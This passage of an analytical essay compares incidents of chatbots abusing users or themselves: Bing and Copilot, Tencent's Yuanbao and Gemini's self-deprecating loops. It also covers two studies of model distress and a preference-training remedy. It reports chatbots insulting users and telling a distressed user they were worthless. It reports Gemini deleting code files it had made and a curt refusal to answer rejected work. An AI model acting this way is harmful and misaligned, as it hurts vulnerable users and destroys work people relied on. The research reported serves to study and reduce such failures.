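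In a follow-up post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It said most people found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft then raised the limits in steps to 15 per session and 150 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

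Reddy sent 20 prompts, more than the number at which Microsoft had seen trouble, and even the looser limit would have ended his session before the last one. But a limit wouldn't have helped if the awkward last prompt was enough on its own, because he could have got the same reply in a new chat. Microsoft's other explanation doesn't fit, because Reddy's tone was neutral throughout.

Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot, and in February 2024 Bloomberg reported more callous replies. Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. When Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked whether he should end it all, Copilot suggested that he might not be a valuable or worthy person, which is close to what Gemini told Reddy nine months later. Microsoft said people had written these prompts to get around its safety systems, and that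 it had strengthened its filters. Fraser denied using any trick. Either way, both users, unlike Reddy, had brought up their own distress, which gave the model a theme to continue.

### Yuanbao

A Chinese case resembles Reddy's more closely. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao, a chatbot Tencent has built into WeChat, every day. Nobody had reported insults from it before January 2026, according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026). Then a user who wanted help improving a website's code got a reply that began "Why are you so annoying?", accused him of wasting people's time and told him to get lost (translation by EyeShenzhen, 2026). The user said his prompts had been entirely appropriate. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, adds that he provided a screen recording and said Yuanbao had abused him twice within two hours.

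Tencent said it had checked the log and confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply, which Google never told the public about Reddy's case. If Tencent's account is true, it rules out a deleted instruction, which remains possible in Reddy's case. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that the company blamed a low-probability error in generating the text and denied that any human had intervened.

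Two insults in two hours are hard to reconcile with the description "low-probability". If the chance were one in a million per reply and the user got another 50 replies after the first insult, the chance of a second would be about one in 20,000. Something had probably made insults more likely in his conversation, possibly the first insult itself if he carried on in the same chat. Several other users also shared abusive replies, including "can't you fix it yourself?", to requests for code changes.

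Tencent promised to prevent similar incidents, but another followed about six weeks later. On Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image and requested several changes. The image then contained an obscene insult about his mother instead of the greeting, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). This time Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in conversations with several turns. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI incidents, calls it a model anomaly.

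Yuanbao's insults about the code were related to its task, as an irritated programmer's might be. Gemini's message was formal and off-topic, so the theory that models learn abuse from arguments over requests for help fits Yuanbao's insults better.

| Case | Did the user provoke it? | Length of conversation | Cause the company named | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Sometimes | Often 15 or more questions | Confusion in long chats, copying the user's tone | Yes, with many users |
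| Copilot, February 2024 | Disputed | Unclear | Prompts written to bypass safeguards | Yes, with several users |
| Gemini, November 2024 | No sign of it | 20 prompts | None | Only when people continued the same chat |
| Yuanbao, January 2026 | No, according to Tencent | Unclear | A low-probability error, then abnormal outputs over several turns | Yes, within hours and again in February |

Tencent first said only that the error was rare, which is hardly more informative than Google calling Gemini's output "non-sensical" to CBS News. To explain the February insult, Tencent pointed to conversations with several turns, as Microsoft did for Bing, but only Microsoft gave a length that outsiders could check (15 or more questions).

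### Gemini's self-abuse in 2025

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records a different problem that Gemini users reported between June and early August 2025. While attempting tasks, the chatbot produced streams of statements such as "I am a failure". In one June session, it called itself a fool that nobody could trust any more and then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself*.

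The best-known log comes from a long debugging session, which PC Gamer described in *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. Gemini started out hopeful, but after repeated failures it said it was going to have "a complete and total mental breakdown". It called itself a disgrace to everything from its profession to every possible universe, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

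This time Google named a cause, which Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, described on 7 August as "an annoying infinite looping bug". He joked that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates to address it.

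A loop explains the repetition. If 86 repetitions were typical, each "I am a disgrace" had about a 1.2% chance of being the last. But a loop does not explain why the repeated sentence was an insult, or why Gemini deleted the files in June. "Less than 1 percent" is also weak reassurance, because even at one reply in 1,000, self-abuse would be five million times as common as a hostile reply that occurs once in five billion.

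### Gemini as a therapy client

*When AI Takes the Couch*, which first appeared in December 2025, looked for similar language by treating chatbots as patients. Khadangi and colleagues asked them open-ended questions from a list for therapists, assured them they were safe and then gave them standard psychological questionnaires. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini accepted the role, but Claude repeatedly declined it and redirected concern towards the user.

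Gemini told the darkest stories. It compared its first stage of training to waking up in a room with "a billion televisions" on at once, and it compared the people who rated its answers to strict parents. It also scored highest on several questionnaires. The table gives each chatbot's highest score across the versions and question formats tested.

| Questionnaire | Maximum | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
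|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 21 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Compulsive behaviour | 72 | 24 | 19 | 65 |
| Dissociation | 100 | 23 | 32 | 88 |

How the models handle tests may explain part of the difference. When ChatGPT and Grok got a whole questionnaire at once, they often recognised it and gave healthy answers. Gemini often kept reporting symptoms even after recognising the test.

An obvious criticism is that a therapist's questions invite a patient's answers. The accounts of therapy in a model's training data include many stories of childhood injury and shame, and someone who promises to keep the model "safe, supported and heard" is practically asking it to play the patient. Khadangi and colleagues tested this objection in 525 sessions, reported in the July 2026 version of their paper. They counted themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement, and compared conditions using Hedges'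 g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

Starting a new chat for every question made little difference overall (g = 0.13, with a 95% range that includes zero), so the stories did not depend on earlier answers. The therapy setting increased the themes by 0.50 overall and by 0.98 for Gemini, compared with a neutral interview. The anxiety scores depended even more on the therapist's manner. Scores that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person appeared in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a cognitive-therapy style, and none with a neutral therapist or one who set firm boundaries.

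The criticism is therefore largely right about the distress. The models also described their training and constraints when the setting was a performance review instead of therapy, which Khadangi and colleagues see as evidence of a stable pattern. That is less striking than it sounds, because a chatbot asked about its past or its weaknesses has little to discuss besides its training and its rules. In any case, Reddy asked Gemini about elderly people, not about itself.

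### Repeated rejection in Gemma and Gemini

*Gemma Needs Help* provides better evidence because its prompts did not ask models how they felt. Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 replies from each of nine models. The tasks included impossible number puzzles, simple questions and real requests that people had made to chatbots. Some of the messages rejecting the models' answers were insulting or sarcastic. When a second model regraded a sample of the replies, 78% of its scores were within one point of the original score.

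Gemma's worst replies were incoherent strings of apologies and sad faces. Replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro were coherent but harshly self-critical, using words such as "unacceptable" and "inexcusable".

To find where the tendency came from, the researchers compared models before and after post-training. They took distressed replies by Gemma, cut each one off while it was still neutral, reworded it so that its style did not favour Gemma, and had the models continue it. Before post-training, 2% of Gemma's continuations became highly distressed, compared with 6% after. For Qwen and OLMo, model families from other developers, the figure after post-training was 0%. All three had apparently learned to express despair in pre-training, and Google's later training made Gemma more likely to do so. Soligo and colleagues could not say which part of that training was responsible because they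 had no access to its details.

#### A remedy that worked on Gemma

Reassuring prompts reduced Gemma's average distress score from 4.3 to 2 out of 10, but 10.5% of its replies still scored at least 5. Training the model to imitate 650 calm replies did not help.

Direct preference optimisation worked far better. This method trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, a better one and a worse one, by reducing the quantity

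$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the calm reply, y⁻ is the frustrated one, π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The setting β controls how strongly the comparison counts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). L falls when the calm reply gains probability relative to the frustrated one. Unlike imitation, this method gives the model examples to avoid as well as examples to follow.

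After training on just 280 pairs, all from number puzzles, the share of Gemma's replies that were highly distressed fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to ordinary questions, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Measurements of its internal activity also showed less negative emotion, so the training had probably not just taught it to hide its distress. But the training did not teach Gemma to recover once a reply had become extremely distressed. When it had to continue such a reply, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5.

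A similar method could have been useful after the message to Reddy, because a developer can pair any known bad reply with a better one, even if the bad reply is too rare to turn up in ordinary reinforcement learning. Google could have paired the hostile message with a plain "False" and added a few hundred variations. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Measuring the benefit would have been much harder than for Gemma, whose distressed replies were common.

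### Insulting the user and insulting itself

The 2025 loops are similar in style to the message to Reddy, but they are a different failure because the chatbot insulted itself rather than the user. A chatbot that calls itself a disgrace may still alarm its user or ruin the work.

The research found little sign that expressing negative emotions leads chatbots to be hostile towards others. Soligo and colleagues had another AI model spend up to 20 turns trying to provoke four emotions in Gemma and other openly available models. Gemma showed the most fear, depression and frustration, but not the most anger, the only one of the four that the researchers defined as including hostility towards the other party. Similarly, in the therapy study, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.84 and 0.91 for anger on an aggression questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, but no more than 0.08 for verbal aggression.

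In the rejection experiments, Gemini Flash came closest to hostility toward the user when it wrote, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". This curt refusal, sent to a user who kept rejecting its work, was much milder than the message telling a student to die.

### Reports from 2026

There appears to be only one report of a hostile reply from Gemini in 2026, and it is weak. *When AI Goes Rogue*, a post by the Workalizer Team, describes a user who wrote on Google's support forum on 12 April that they had typed rows of dots to see how Gemini would react. Gemini reportedly called them "childish", "pathetic" and "garbage", accused them of wasting its time and later mocked their eyesight. Workalizer sells software for businesses that use Google's office tools, and its post relies on this one account, with no shared transcript. If the story is true, the meaningless input resembles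 Reddy's garbled last prompt, although these insults, unlike those sent to Reddy, were about what the user had done.

One might have expected more reports, because the Gemini app had about ten times as many monthly users in July 2026 as in October 2024. If each person used it as much as before, Gemini would now produce five billion replies in about ten days, compared with an estimated 110 days in 2024. At a rate of one publicised case per five billion replies, there would be a new one about every ten days.

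The lack of such cases may mean that Google's newer models or filters are better. It may also mean that the 2024 estimate was too high, as estimates based on a single newsworthy event tend to be. Declining press interest in rude chatbots may be part of the explanation, but it is probably not all of it, because Yuanbao's insults made international news in 2026.

### A trait of Google's models?

Google's models, or at least Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, are probably more prone than other companies' models to expressing distress about themselves. *Gemma Needs Help* gave every model the same prompts and found enormous differences, which memorable anecdotes can't explain. The choice of test may still have made Google look unusual, because stories about Gemini's breakdowns were already circulating when the researchers designed their experiments. A different kind of pressure might have revealed distress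 in another company's models. In an earlier, informal test, Soligo and colleagues also saw negative emotion in a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-multimodal, and they note that Anthropic found signs of distress in Claude Opus 4.6.

There is no good evidence that Google's chatbots are especially prone to abusing users. The best-documented cases come from three companies, and Microsoft's and Tencent's chatbots each insulted people in more separate conversations than Gemini is known to have. The companies can't be ranked, because their numbers of users and the chances of a case becoming public differ too much. "Please die" was also so memorable that people had reason to connect later Gemini failures with it, including the Gavalas case, even though the chatbot in that case was affectionate.

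Soligo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and others in which language models tended to tone down negative emotional content, but Google's Gemma preserved more of it than the others. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same tendency, Reddy's long conversation about abuse and neglect might have affected it more than it would have affected a rival chatbot. This is speculative, because it assumes that two different models behave alike, and Gemini had already discussed the same material politely 19 times.
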